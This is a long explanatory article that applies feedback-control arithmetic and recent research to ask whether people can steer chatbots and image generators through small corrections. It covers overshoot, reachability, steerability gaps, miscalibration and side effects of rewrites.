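# Can humans steer AI systems through small incremental corrections?

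## How a correction loop works

People guide AI systems largely by correcting them. They look at the output, ask for a change, and look again. For example, a user might have a chatbot draft a letter to a landlord, ask for it to be "slightly less formal", and then either accept the new draft or ask for another change. A slower version of this cycle occurs when a company trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The hope that humans can keep powerful AI systems safe by correcting them as they go also depends on this cycle. Engineers have long studied such cycles as feedback control, and much of their vocabulary applies to AI.

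People who continue past a chatbot's first answer usually go on to refine it. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covered 9,830 conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from a single week. In 85.7% of them, the user built on earlier exchanges to refine the work instead of taking the first answer. The sample included only conversations with several exchanges, so the share among all uses is lower.

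### The parts of the loop

The target is the degree of formality the user has in mind. The readout is the measurement the user relies on, which here is an impression from reading the letter. In other cases it may be a score or a test result. The error is the gap between the readout and the target. The correction is the message meant to shrink that gap, and the response is the change in the letter that follows.

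*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversation in the notation of control theory. The text after turn t is the state x_t, the user's message is the input u_t, and a function h turns the text into a measurement, y_t = h(x_t). Each new text depends on all the earlier texts and messages, so the instruction "slightly less formal" can have a different effect in the fourth turn than in the first.

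The Caltech page for a textbook on feedback calls a system closed loop when its parts influence each other in a cycle, and open loop when that cycle is broken. In *When control meets large language models*, Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026) treat a prompt by itself as open-loop control. An unchecked prompt works if the user can predict what it will do. Checking the result is more useful when the user can't. *Physical AI* (2026) makes the same point about machines: feedback is most useful when the controller's model of the system is incomplete.

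A correction also has to give a direction, such as "slightly less formal." A request like "make it better" gives almost none. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (2025) compared vague and targeted feedback over repeated turns and found that after a few turns vague requests often stopped helping or lowered quality, while targeted ones reliably changed the attribute they named.

### Where a correction can act

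The chatbot runs on a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a word. The model's input is the prompt, which includes the user's latest message and the conversation so far. A turn is one message and one reply. Asking again changes the prompt without changing the model.

A correction can also act inside the model. To make each prediction, the model computes long lists of numbers called activations. Activation steering adds another list to them while the model generates text. Nosrati and colleagues write this as â = a + λv, where a is the original activation, v is a direction that represents some quality such as informality, and λ is the strength. Someone who wants slightly less formal text can increase λ slightly. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) found that as strength increases, cases of too little steering give way to cases of too much,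 and steering succeeds most often at strengths in between.

The third place is the model's weights, the numbers set during training, which stay the same from one conversation to the next. Fine-tuning changes them through further training, usually on far fewer examples than the original training used. Nosrati and colleagues describe one common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, as a control loop. People judge the model's answers, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and training then adjusts the language model to score well on the predictions. These predictions, which stand in for people's judgements, are the loop's readout.

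Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, compare the model's behaviour to a path across a landscape. A prompt changes where the path starts, steering deflects it on the way, and fine-tuning reshapes the landscape. If a correction turns out to be a mistake, a user can delete a message and an engineer can turn off steering by setting λ back to zero. But fine-tuning is hard to undo without returning to a saved copy of the model, and it can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change.

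### The arithmetic of repeated correction

Suppose formality runs on a scale where the user wants 50 and the first draft scores 58. The error is 8. In each round the user asks for the whole of the remaining difference, and the letter moves by g times the amount requested. This multiple is the gain, and a gain of 1 means that the letter moves exactly as far as the user asked. Each round then removes g times the error, which leaves

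next error = (1 − g) × error

and after n rounds (1 − g)ⁿ times the error at the start.

| Gain | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Course of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | shrinks from one side |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | gone at once |
| 1.5 | 8 | −4 | 2 | −1 | overshoots, but shrinks |
| 2 | 8 | −8 | 8 | −8 | swings for ever |
| 2.5 | 8 | −12 | 18 | −27 | overshoots and grows |

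In the bottom row the drafts score 38, then 68, then 23. The error shrinks towards zero only if 1 − g lies between −1 and 1, so the loop converges when the gain, g, is greater than 0 and less than 2. When g is above 1, each correction overshoots the target, but the loop still converges as long as each swing is smaller than the one before. When g is negative, every correction moves the draft away from the target.

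Users can't set the model's gain, but they can choose how much of the difference to ask for. If the gain is 2.5 and the user asks for a fifth of the difference each time, every round removes half the error. The mathematical case for small corrections is that if the response is proportional and goes in the right direction, some size of request is small enough for the loop to converge, and the user can find it without knowing the gain. But small corrections can be slow, and a loop that removes a tenth of the error per round needs 20 rounds to bring an error of 8 below 1.

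Another remedy is to start with a large gain and reduce it after an overshoot. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, gives a reference rule that halves the gain whenever the error changes sign. Under this rule, the errors in the bottom row of the table would be 8, −12, 3, 1.1 instead of 8, −12, 18, −27.

Zhang's experiments used a simpler loop, without the halving, that is close to the textbook case. The readout was the margin by which a model's score for the right answer to a multiple-choice question exceeded its average score for the wrong ones, averaged over a batch of questions. A program subtracted this margin from a target, multiplied the difference by 0.15, added the result to the steering strength and measured again, up to twelve times. With steering directions computed from the test questions themselves, two of the three methods for choosing where to intervene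 brought the margin to within 0.3 of the target in 47 of 48 attempts on science and technology questions. The same methods succeeded in only 7 of 48 attempts when the directions were averaged over other questions, and three of those 48 had been within tolerance before any steering.

The simple model helps explain the gap. The gain of Zhang's loop is 0.15 times the slope of the response, which is the change in the margin per unit of strength. With the averaged directions, the slope had the wrong sign in half the runs, so the gain in those runs was negative and further corrections could only make things worse. Feedback can compensate for a lot of uncertainty about the size of the response, but it can't by itself correct for a push in the wrong direction.

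Correction loops that rely on words are less orderly. Cheng and colleagues asked three models for a story with a given level of formality and scored each story automatically. For up to five turns, they told the model the requested score, the actual score, and whether the story was too formal or too informal. This feedback was about as precise as verbal correction can be, yet the stories still strongly overshot the target instead of converging on it. The models had three or four billion weights, far fewer than the leading chatbots have, so although the experiment shows that overshoot happens in conversation, it doesn't show how often today's users encounter it.

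A correction loop can stop changing before it reaches the user's target. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 scientific abstracts ten times each, always with the same general request to improve the writing and keep the content. At the default randomness setting, the edits shrank exponentially towards a small floor. Measured above that floor, each round's edit was about 40% of the one before, which matches the simple model with a gain of 0.6. But no user had set a target score. The text settled where the model had little left to change, and a user who wanted something else would have seen the edits shrink in the same way. *CyberCorrect* (2026), which applies control theory to models that correct their own answers, counts a loop as converged when the estimated severity of the error barely changes between rounds, so a loop stuck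 at an error of 8 would count as converged.

### What the arithmetic assumes

The condition on g assumes that the gain stays the same from round to round. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (Tabach, 2026) gives reason to doubt this. Tabach asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, to raise the share of working time that went to one task, using ten words from "slightly" to "drastically". When the share started at 0 or 5%, the stronger words moved it about 40 percentage points further than the weaker ones. When it started at 75%, all ten words raised it to 80%. Some of this is sensible, since a share near its ceiling has less room to grow, but a correction's effect in one round is still a poor guide to its effect in the next.

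The arithmetic also depends on the user judging the letter correctly. If the user reads every letter as 5 points more formal than it is, the loop brings the perceived formality to 50 and the actual formality to 45, where it stays. If the user's errors are instead random and average zero, with a standard deviation of σ, the letter's formality keeps varying around the target, with a standard deviation that settles at σ × √(g / (2 − g)). That is 0.58σ for a gain of 0.5 and 1.73σ for a gain of 1.5. A higher gain also makes the loop react more strongly to the user's mistakes, so small corrections have an advantage here even where large ones would converge.

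### A response with only two levels

The most important assumption is smoothness. Suppose the model can read the request in only two ways, producing a letter that scores either 58 for formality (stiff) or 38 (chatty). The user asks for slightly less formality and gets 58 again. After another request or two, the model switches to the other reading and the draft drops to 38. A request for slightly more formality sends it back to 58. The error runs 8, 8, −12, 8, −12, and no draft reaches the target of 50.

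Smaller corrections don't help. The gain is zero except at the threshold, where even the tiniest further request moves the letter by 20 points. Smaller corrections locate the threshold more exactly, but there is no letter at 50 on either side of it. The user has to do something other than ask for more or less, such as rewriting a paragraph by hand or supplying a letter in the right tone.

Averages can hide the problem. If the model near the threshold writes a stiff letter six times in ten and a chatty one otherwise, the mean score is exactly 50 even though every letter is wrong. Zhang found a similar problem when steering the sentiment of short texts. The average over a batch could be close to its goal while individual cases were far from theirs.

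Real models produce far more than two letters, but Cheng and colleagues point out that text is still made of discrete pieces, so even a continuous score can take only separate values. They count a target as reached when the output comes within a set tolerance. Gaps between the available outputs matter to the user only if they are wider than the error the user can accept. Tabach's model switched abruptly between acting and declining to act near the limit of its task, so such gaps aren't purely hypothetical.

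The letter to the landlord can therefore go wrong in several ways, as can any attempt to steer an AI system by small corrections. The system may be unable to reach the target from where it starts. A correction may change something the user didn't ask to change, or change the right thing by too much or too little. Behaviour may jump from one reading of the request to another instead of moving gradually. Repeated rounds may circle the target or settle somewhere else instead of closing in on it. The human may also not see the error in time to correct it.

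## Whether the target can be reached at all

Repeated corrections can lead a model only to something it can write. Suppose a user wants a chatbot to write a particular letter. The letter is producible if any prompt would make the chatbot write it, and reachable if some series of messages leads to it from the current draft. A degree of formality is controllable if some series of messages leads to it from nearly every draft the user might start with. The user may still fail to find those messages, and a model's steerability is how well users do find them.

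### Whether a steering prompt exists

The earliest formal work examined only whether a user can steer a chatbot to a target at all. In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) defined a meaning as a set of sentences that count as equivalent, and argued that a user can bring a well-trained chatbot to any meaning, though perhaps only with a small probability. They also concluded that chatbots meet a stricter standard, under which they must reach the target almost certainly, as long as only meaningful sentences count. Their main concern was an adversary who steers a chatbot somewhere harmful and can keep trying until it works. A small probability is less useful to someone using a chatbot to write to a landlord, because a reply that comes up once in a thousand attempts takes a thousand attempts on average to get.

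Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, used a search program to find prompts that would make a language model predict a chosen token, one of the word fragments in which the model reads and writes. For short passages of Wikipedia text, the program looked for up to ten tokens that, placed before the passage, would make the target the model's most likely next token. It succeeded more than 97% of the time in all three models tested when the target was the token that actually came next. For the 75 tokens that the model rated most likely, it succeeded at least 85% of the time. When the targets came from the whole range of likelihood, the success rate for one model, Falcon-7b, fell to 46%. Even so, adding four tokens or fewer could sometimes turn one of the least likely tokens into the most likely one.

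The 46% is a lower bound, because a failed search doesn't prove that no prompt exists. Showing that a target is out of reach requires a proof, and Bhargava and colleagues gave one for self-attention, the step in which a model passes information between tokens. The existing text pulls the output away from the target by some amount, and each added token can offset only a limited amount of that pull. If the pull is more than k times the limit for one token, no prompt of k tokens or fewer can reach the target. The proof covers only a single layer, though, and a chatbot has many.

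A search program has several advantages over a person. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, which makes about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible ten-token prompts. For all but the shortest prompts, the program used the model's gradients, internal quantities that indicate which token swaps are likely to help. Its prompts also didn't have to make sense. A user sees only the reply, writes in ordinary sentences and gives up after a few tries. The program also needed the model to produce only a single token, while a user who wants a letter written needs hundreds.

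### Whether people find it

Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, measured how far people fall short when a suitable output certainly exists. They split a user's total shortfall into two parts:

best imaginable − what the user gets = (best imaginable − best producible) + (best producible − what the user gets)

Vafa and colleagues distinguish the producibility gap, where a model can't make what the user wants, from the steerability gap, where it can but the user can't get it to. Many standard tests measure only what a model can produce. Earlier tests with human users mixed the two gaps, since a poor picture could result from either. Vafa and colleagues removed the producibility gap by taking each goal from the model itself. They had an image generator make a picture, showed it to someone, and asked that person to reproduce it by prompting the same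 generator.

Using ten image generators, 277 people tried to reproduce 554 goal images, with five attempts at each. Other people rated 60% of the results unsatisfactory as copies of the goal, including 27% they rated very unsatisfactory, and were very satisfied with only 10%. They judged the fifth image closer to the goal than the first in 62% of cases, where chance would give 50%. This figure ranged from 51% to 74% depending on the generator.

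Some of that improvement came from having several tries. Vafa and colleagues gave a language model each user's first prompt and had it write variations without seeing the goal or any of the images. When the model rewrote the prompt as many times as the person had, its best attempt achieved 52% of the improvement people made between their first and best images. With 20 rewrites, it achieved 87%. People did learn something from looking at the output, but unguided variation would have given them about half of their progress.

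The generator was also part of the problem. Raters compared each first prompt with the goal image and the image the generator had made from that prompt, and found that 54% of the prompts described the goal better. In those cases the user had said roughly the right thing and the generator had drawn something else. The share was no lower on the fifth attempt.

A smaller test with five language models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave an even weaker result. Users had to get a model to rewrite a news headline to match a particular target. Raters judged the last attempt closer to the target than the first only 47% of the time, which is within the margin of error of chance. One user was aiming for a mock-academic headline about the actor Michael Gandolfini's "artistic evolution". The first attempt had that phrase and the academic tone. The user then asked for something less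 scientific, with plainer words and the actor's name. By the fifth attempt, the headline included the name but had lost the phrase and the tone.

The rules made this task harder than everyday writing, because users weren't allowed to type any word that appeared only in the goal headline. Someone who knows the exact wording they want would normally just write it. The image results are better evidence about ordinary use, since users can't produce the image they want by typing it themselves.

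An earlier measure of steerability is the expected number of tries a person needs to succeed. Vodrahalli and Zou (2023), in *ArtWhisperer*, ran an online game in which players prompted an image generator to match a target picture and saw a similarity score out of 100 after each try. They recorded 51,026 tries at 191 targets. For each target, they sorted the scores into five bands, worked out how often players moved from one band to another, and used those rates to simulate how many tries a player would need to reach the top band, 81 to 100. Pictures of cities and nature took fewer tries than art and fantasy. The simulation assumes that a player's next score depends only on the current band, so it leaves out anything the player has learned. The measure also doesn't separate the two gaps, because some of the targets were photographs that the generator might have been unable to match.

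Players mostly made small edits to their previous prompt. On average, an edit raised the score 48.6% of the time and left it within a point 10.2% of the time, so about 41% of edits lowered it. The average score still rose from 51.9 on the first prompt to 70.3. A player who can go back to the best prompt so far can improve even if most edits fail. A chatbot user who keeps replying in the same conversation has to go back deliberately.

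In *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Prompts?*, Trinh, Seidenberger and colleagues (2025) found more benefit from repeated attempts. Twenty university students each had ten tries at ten target images. Similarity to the target improved over about the first six tries and then levelled off. When participants ranked their own images, 65 of the 150 top choices came from the last two tries, compared with the 30 expected from an even spread. Showing participants a similarity score as they worked made no significant difference.

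One likely reason these results differ from those of Vafa and colleagues is the random seed, the number that fixes the random part of image generation. Trinh and colleagues used one seed for the targets and every attempt, so any change in the picture came from the change in wording. In the main test by Vafa and colleagues, the seed varied, so a better prompt could produce a worse picture by chance. When they restricted a generator to a single seed, users got closer to their goals, but the generator could make only a narrower range of pictures. Letting users pick their own seeds made no significant difference, presumably because they couldn't know which seed had produced the goal.

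### Choosing instead of describing

Much of the difficulty is putting a picture into words. *PolyGandr* (2026) presents an interface for exploring generated images, based on the observation that a user may recognise a good variation without knowing how to ask for it. Vafa and colleagues tested this kind of remedy with 500 people. After one written prompt, the user saw two variations of the current image and either chose one or kept the current image. The program made each variation by mixing fresh random noise into the noise used to generate the current image.

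The amount of noise mixed in sets the step size, as does the share of an error corrected in one round. Large steps may help early on, while small ones may suit a user who keeps rejecting suggestions. In one version of the method, a program learned the step sizes by reinforcement learning, in 60,000 practice runs with a simulated user who always chose the image closest to the goal.

| Method | Average gain, varied images | Ended closer, varied images | Average gain, tile patterns | Ended closer, tile patterns |
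|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 0.025 | 55% | 0.029 | 56% |
| Choosing images, untrained step sizes | 0.040 | 62% | 0.053 | 67% |
| Choosing images, learned step sizes | 0.053 | 74% | 0.072 | 71% |

The gains are changes in an automatic similarity score from each user's first image to their last. Choosing images with learned step sizes more than doubled the gain from rewriting prompts, both for varied scenes and for abstract tile patterns that are hard to describe. But all the gains were modest. In the main study, users' images scored 0.65 on average on the same measure. The experiment used an old and fairly small generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, because the method needs access to a model's internals. It still shows that how close a user can get to the target depends on the form that corrections take as well as on the model.

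### Measuring what a model can reach

Studies of people don't show whether a failure is specific to one starting point. Cheng and colleagues, who described conversation in the notation of control theory, also gave a way to estimate what a model can reach from a given opening. If x_0 is the opening and y_t is the score of the text after t turns, the reachable set is

R(x_0, t) = { y : some inputs u_0, …, u_{t−1} give y_t = y }

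A score is controllable if a model can reach it from every opening. Because a single odd opening could rule a score out, Cheng and colleagues use a looser version, the α-controllable set, which contains the scores that a model can reach from at least a fraction 1 − α of openings. For example, if a model can produce a five-word sentence from three of four possible openings, five words is in the α-controllable set for α = 0.25. The experiments used α = 0.1, so a score had to be reachable from at least 90% of openings.

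The definition also needs the tolerance that Cheng and colleagues allow around each target. A model with a vocabulary of V tokens can write at most Vⁿ different texts of n tokens, but a formality scale from 0 to 1 has infinitely many points, so nearly all exact scores are unreachable for any model. With a tolerance of 0.1, ten bins of width 0.1 cover the scale.

They then estimate the reachable set by sampling, which means sending randomly chosen requests and recording where the outputs land. They ignore any bin that receives less than a share p of the outputs. To find how many samples are enough, take a bin that receives at least that share. One sample misses it with probability at most 1 − p, and m independent samples all miss it with probability at most (1 − p)ᵐ. With N bins, the chance of missing at least one of them is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. Keeping this below a chosen risk δ, and taking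 at least one sample per bin, gives

m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

For N = 10, δ = 0.05 and p = 0.05, the second term is log(0.005) / log(0.95), or about 103.3, so 104 samples are enough. The bound is cautious because it makes no assumptions about how the model works. In a check on one model, about 40 samples were enough. Rarer outputs need more samples, and lowering p to 0.01 raises the requirement to 528.

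A similar bound gives the number of openings to test, which is 57 when α = 0.1 and the permitted error and the risk are both 0.05. Each opening needs its own set of samples and a risk below 0.05, because the chances of a mistake add up over the 57 openings.

The choice of p also distinguishes this notion of reach from the one in Bhargava and colleagues' search. In their sense, an output is reachable if even one prompt among billions produces it, but that prompt would almost never turn up among 104 ordinary requests. The sampled version is more relevant to a user who works by ordinary requests.

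### What small models reached

Cheng and colleagues ran their formality test on SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. After an unrelated opening, the model had up to five turns to reach the requested formality, with exact feedback after each miss. Without examples, none of the models could reach the whole scale from 90% of openings, although the range they could reach grew over the turns. When the first request included five sample texts, rated from 0% to 100% formal, Qwen and Gemma covered the whole scale by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3 still didn't.

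Qwen and Gemma reached more of the scale with five examples and a single turn than with five turns of feedback and no examples. In its conversations, Qwen tended to pick the sample text nearest to the requested score and change a few words. This may explain the difference, because the examples gave it a starting point near every target. When asked for 25.65%, it wrote a sentence that scored 12.27%, and its second attempt scored 25.24%.

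At the top of the scale, this approach got stuck. Asked for a formality score of 96.31%, Qwen wrote a text that scored 99.72%. Each time it was told the text was too formal, it slightly reworded an order to proceed to a designated location, and these versions scored 99.64%, 99.62% and 99.64%. The last reply shown repeated an earlier one word for word. These misses are within the tolerance of 0.1, so they don't count against controllability, but the feedback had stopped having any useful effect. Elsewhere on the scale, the overshoot that Cheng and colleagues reported was more visible with the five examples than without them, for both Qwen and Gemma, even though the examples widened the reachable range.

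Among Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, tested without examples, larger models could reach more of the formality scale, but accuracy improved mostly among the smallest models and then levelled off. The 14-billion-parameter model still missed the requested score by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for scores picked at random. With five examples, the 4-billion-parameter model had a median error of 0.09, so a user of a small model could gain more from supplying examples than from switching to a larger model.

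Success on one task did not reliably predict success on another. Qwen3-4B covered the whole formality scale when given examples, but only 7% of the range when asked for a given average word length. It often used stock sentences, such as the one about the quick brown fox. Gemma covered 61% of the word-length range but couldn't reliably produce both odd and even numbers when asked for one or the other.

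Image generators had trouble with equally simple requests. Cheng and colleagues asked for between 0 and 20 objects of one kind on a white background. The best generator, FLUX-s, produced more objects when asked for more, but was typically off by about 3.5. When asked to put an object in a corner or the centre, the generators tended to put it in the centre. Across these requests, FLUX-s placed the object in every position at least once, but it did not reliably use the position requested.

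The gap between what a model can produce and what a user can get by asking is even wider for colour saturation. FLUX-s and another generator, SDXL, produced images across the whole range of saturation, but the correlation between the level requested and the level delivered was below 0.1, so users had almost no influence over which level they got. Even when a model can produce the target, a request may therefore move the output by the wrong amount, or even in the wrong direction.

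These tests used only small, open language models. The trend with size suggests that the leading chatbots can reach more outputs, but a guarantee applies only to the model, kinds of request, openings and scoring program for which it was obtained. In *Controllable AI*, Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) propose controllers that monitor and correct a model's internal states while it generates text, which could give access to outputs that messages alone don't reach.

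Most real requests also involve several targets at once. The user may want the letter to be less formal but just as firm and no longer than before. Three independent qualities with ten bins each make 1,000 combinations, and if all are equally likely, the bound requires about 9,900 samples from every opening. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method scales badly here and recommend coarser bins. Classifying outputs only as safe or unsafe takes two bins, and 72 samples are then enough with the original values of δ and p.

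## Whether a correction changes the right thing by the right amount

A user who asks for a slightly less formal letter wants a small drop in formality and no other change. The change in formality may be miscalibrated, leaving the new draft far too casual or hardly different from the old one. The correction may also have side effects, such as making the letter shorter or less firm. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to measure miscalibration and side effects separately.

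### Splitting the error in two

They treat a text as a point in a space with one axis for each attribute, scaled from 0 to 1. The original text is z₀, the target is z\* and the rewrite is ẑ. The steering error is the distance from the rewrite to the target, ‖z\* − ẑ‖. It has a part that lies along the direction from z₀ to z\*, and a part at right angles to it:

miscalibration = error along the requested direction / ‖z\* − z₀‖

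side effects = error across the requested direction / ‖ẑ − z₀‖

Miscalibration is thus relative to the change the user asked for, while the side-effect score is relative to the change the model made.

Suppose the axes are reading difficulty and formality, and a text starts at (0.4, 0.4). The user wants it harder to read but no more formal, so the target is (0.6, 0.4). The rewrite lands at (0.7, 0.7). The steering error is √(0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.316. The user asked for a 0.2 increase in difficulty and got 0.3, so the miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5. Formality rose by 0.3, and the text moved √(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.424 in total, so the side-effect score is 0.3 / 0.424 = 0.71.

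In the terms of the correction loop, the gain g was 1.5. Miscalibration is always |1 − g|, so it doesn't distinguish overshoot from undershoot, and a rewrite that stopped at a difficulty of 0.5 would also score 0.5. A side-effect score of 0.71 means the text moved as far off the requested direction as along it. A model that returns the text untouched has no side effects but a miscalibration of 1, so neither score is much use without the other.

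### Tests on rewritten text

Chang and colleagues used formulas to measure reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length in words. Reading difficulty depends on sentence length and syllables per word, and a step of 0.1 on its scale is about one American school grade. Formality compares the share of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles with the share of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections.

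The test used 64 texts from news articles, social media, novels and television recaps, with 32 targets for each text, for a total of 2,048 requests. Each target changed three attributes by 0.1 to 0.7 and left the fourth alone. The prompt used "slightly" for changes below 0.2, "much" for changes above 0.5, and no modifier in between. Chang and colleagues spread the targets evenly, so unusual requests such as "more formal but shorter" counted as much as common ones.

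The largest Llama model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for attribute levels picked at random. Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change, with a median miscalibration of 0.667 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 0.455 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Size did little to reduce side effects. Llama 3.3 had the best median for side effects in its family, 0.718, which means that at least half of its rewrites moved further off the requested direction than along it. GPT-4.1 and models from DeepSeek and Qwen showed the same pattern.

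Better prompts didn't solve the problem. The standard request already included an instruction to change nothing else, even if the result sounded awkward. With the small Llama model, replacing that instruction with concrete editing advice cut median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, but side effects stayed high under every wording. Generating four attempts with the same model and keeping the one closest to the target lowered the median error to 0.404, below GPT-4.1's 0.429 from one attempt. The model could therefore produce good rewrites, but rarely did. Doubling the number of attempts never lowered the median error by more than 0.031.

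Chang and colleagues then trained the small model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for rewrites close to the target. They used only two attributes, difficulty and formality, and each request was to change one of them. The figures are means over 1,024 requests.

| Version of the model | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
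| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Rewarded for low miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Rewarded for few side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Rewarded for low steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training on the whole steering error worked better than giving the untrained model 128 attempts, but nearly all of the improvement came from reducing miscalibration. The comparison is a little unfair to the trained model, because the untrained model copied the original text in 13.2% of cases and so avoided side effects by changing nothing, which the trained model no longer did. Rewarding the model for only one kind of accuracy made the other kind worse.

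### Why attributes move together

When asked only to make a text harder, Llama 3.3 tended to make it more formal as well. The formulas don't require this, since a long sentence can be chatty. But difficult texts tend to be formal in ordinary writing. A contract, for example, has long sentences, long words and many nouns, and a model that learns from such texts can pick up these features together. Llama 3.3's steering error was 0.404 when a request followed this correlation (harder and more formal, for instance) and 0.535 when it went against it.

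Correlations in ordinary text may be only part of the explanation. Chang and colleagues statistically removed the influence of the original text and the instruction from the small model's rewrites. Many of the remaining correlations between attributes had the opposite sign to those in the original texts, which suggests that the model adds some correlations of its own.

Reinforcement learning appeared to loosen the coupling, but mostly because side effects increased on the easy requests, which went with the correlation. Side effects rose from 0.216 to 0.322 on those requests and fell only from 0.330 to 0.317 on the hard requests, which went against the correlation. The difference between the two groups shrank from 0.114 to 0.005.

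Naming an attribute that should stay the same can weaken control over the one being changed. Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, asked three models with 11 to 14 billion parameters for texts at five levels of an attribute. A stronger model ranked the texts, and a correlation of 1 meant that the ranking matched the request perfectly. When Gemma wrote stories, its correlation for clarity was 0.92, but it fell to 0.35 once the prompt also set a level of politeness. Qwen's fell only from 0.89 to 0.74.

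The user can instead repair the side effect in the next round, but the repair has side effects too. Suppose that raising difficulty by one unit raises formality by k, and lowering formality by one unit lowers difficulty by m. A user who raises difficulty by the r units needed also makes the text too formal by kr. Removing the extra formality lowers difficulty by kmr, which is the new error. Each pair of corrections therefore multiplies the error by km, so alternating between them converges only if km is below 1. In the worked example, formality rose as much as difficulty did, so k is 1. If m is also 1, the second correction returns the text to where it started, even without counting any unwanted changes that build up over many edits.

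A program can also reject edits that do damage. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adjusted the reading level of passages by having a model replace words or restructure sentences. Ordinary code measured each result and rejected it if too many of the original names, numbers and keywords were missing. Between 92.5% and 98.8% of passages ended at the requested level, after fewer than two rounds on average. The check would still accept a change from "increased by 20 percent" to "decreased by 20 percent", because it covers only names, numbers and keywords.

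### Small requests and large rewrites

Even a small correction can have large side effects, because the model may replace the user's sentences with sentences in its own usual style whenever it rewrites. Suppose every rewrite adds an unwanted 0.3 to formality, whatever the request. If the model carries out a requested change of 0.6 exactly, the side-effect score is 0.3 / √(0.6² + 0.3²), or 0.45. For a requested change of 0.1, the score is 0.95, and the unwanted change is three times the requested one.

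Code allows a direct test because researchers who plant a bug know the smallest edit that would fix it. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted bugs in 400 short functions, half of which could be fixed by changing a single token. They measured the size of the model's edit as a fraction of the code and subtracted the size of the minimal edit. In one case, the minimal fix changed one line, while GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60. Both versions passed the same tests.

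Large side effects therefore persist in 2026 models, at least in code, but the models differ a great deal. GPT-5.5 at its high setting had an average excess of 0.299, more than four times that of Claude Opus 4.7. Neither larger size nor more reasoning reliably reduced the excess. Asking models to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131, and the share of successful repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points.

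A similar instruction had achieved little in Chang and colleagues' tests. One likely reason is that changing the formality of a text affects nearly every sentence, whereas a bug is in one place, so the model can fix it without changing the rest of the function.

Training helped more than prompting. Zhu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with a reward that fell as the excess grew, so a working repair with an excess above 0.3 scored worse than a failed one. On kinds of bug it hadn't met in training, the model's average excess was 0.050, compared with 0.189 for a version rewarded only for working code. Training the model to imitate minimal fixes was less successful, as it then repaired 93% of bugs of familiar kinds but only 46% of bugs of new kinds.

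### Whether users mind

Some of these extra changes may be welcome. Someone who asks for a more difficult text may also expect a more formal one, and 64% of the largest rewrites in the code study added safety checks that a programmer might want. Chang and colleagues reply that their attributes can vary independently, and that they chose them as illustrations without claiming that every user should care about them. A stronger answer is that their standard prompt explicitly ruled out other changes, but this doesn't cover the many users who never say what should stay the same.

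The formulas can also show a side effect that a reader wouldn't notice. After reinforcement learning, the small Llama model made a news article much more informal by filling it with "like" and "totally". The average sentence grew from 23 words to 33, and the measured reading level rose from grade 9.9 to grade 12.6, although few people would find the chatty version harder to read. When a language model compared originals with rewrites, it agreed with the formulas on 67% to 84% of pairs, depending on the attribute. The code measure has better support. It matched the majority view of three developers about which repair was easier to review in 94.8% of the cases where they had a preference.

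### Broad and specific targets

Fine control can also mean hitting a more specific target, whatever the size of the change. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested control at three levels of detail in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*. At the broadest level, for example, a model had to express autonomy. At the next level it had to do this by describing self-directed choices, and at the most specific level it had to use the word "self-authored". Another model scored each answer from 0 to 4 on expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was a type of average that drops sharply if any one of the three scores is low.

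On personality traits, Gemma 2 with a plain prompt scored 2.99, 3.21 and 3.17 at the broadest, middle and most specific levels. A common form of activation steering, which uses the average difference between activations for matching and non-matching answers, scored 3.10, 3.10 and 0.05. The last score is no better than without steering. A steering direction learned through training scored higher at the most specific level, at 2.12, but still well below the prompt. Prompts have an advantage because they can contain the required word. The models were fairly small and dated from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about the best current systems.

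### How much is "slightly"?

Chang and colleagues accept that some miscalibration is to be expected because "slightly" has no fixed size. To allow for this, they grouped the results into the same ranges that determined the wording, so any increase of less than 0.2 counted as "slightly" more. The boundaries are still a matter of choice, but the vagueness of "slightly" doesn't affect the findings on side effects.

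For at least one model, several of these words are interchangeable. When Tabach asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to spend more time on a task without telling it the current share, it chose 50% for "slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" in every run with randomness turned off. "Moderately" typically produced 45%, less than "slightly". The ten words produced only five typical amounts. A user who moves from "slightly" to "somewhat" may therefore get no further change. Tabach didn't test people, who may not reliably distinguish between these words either.

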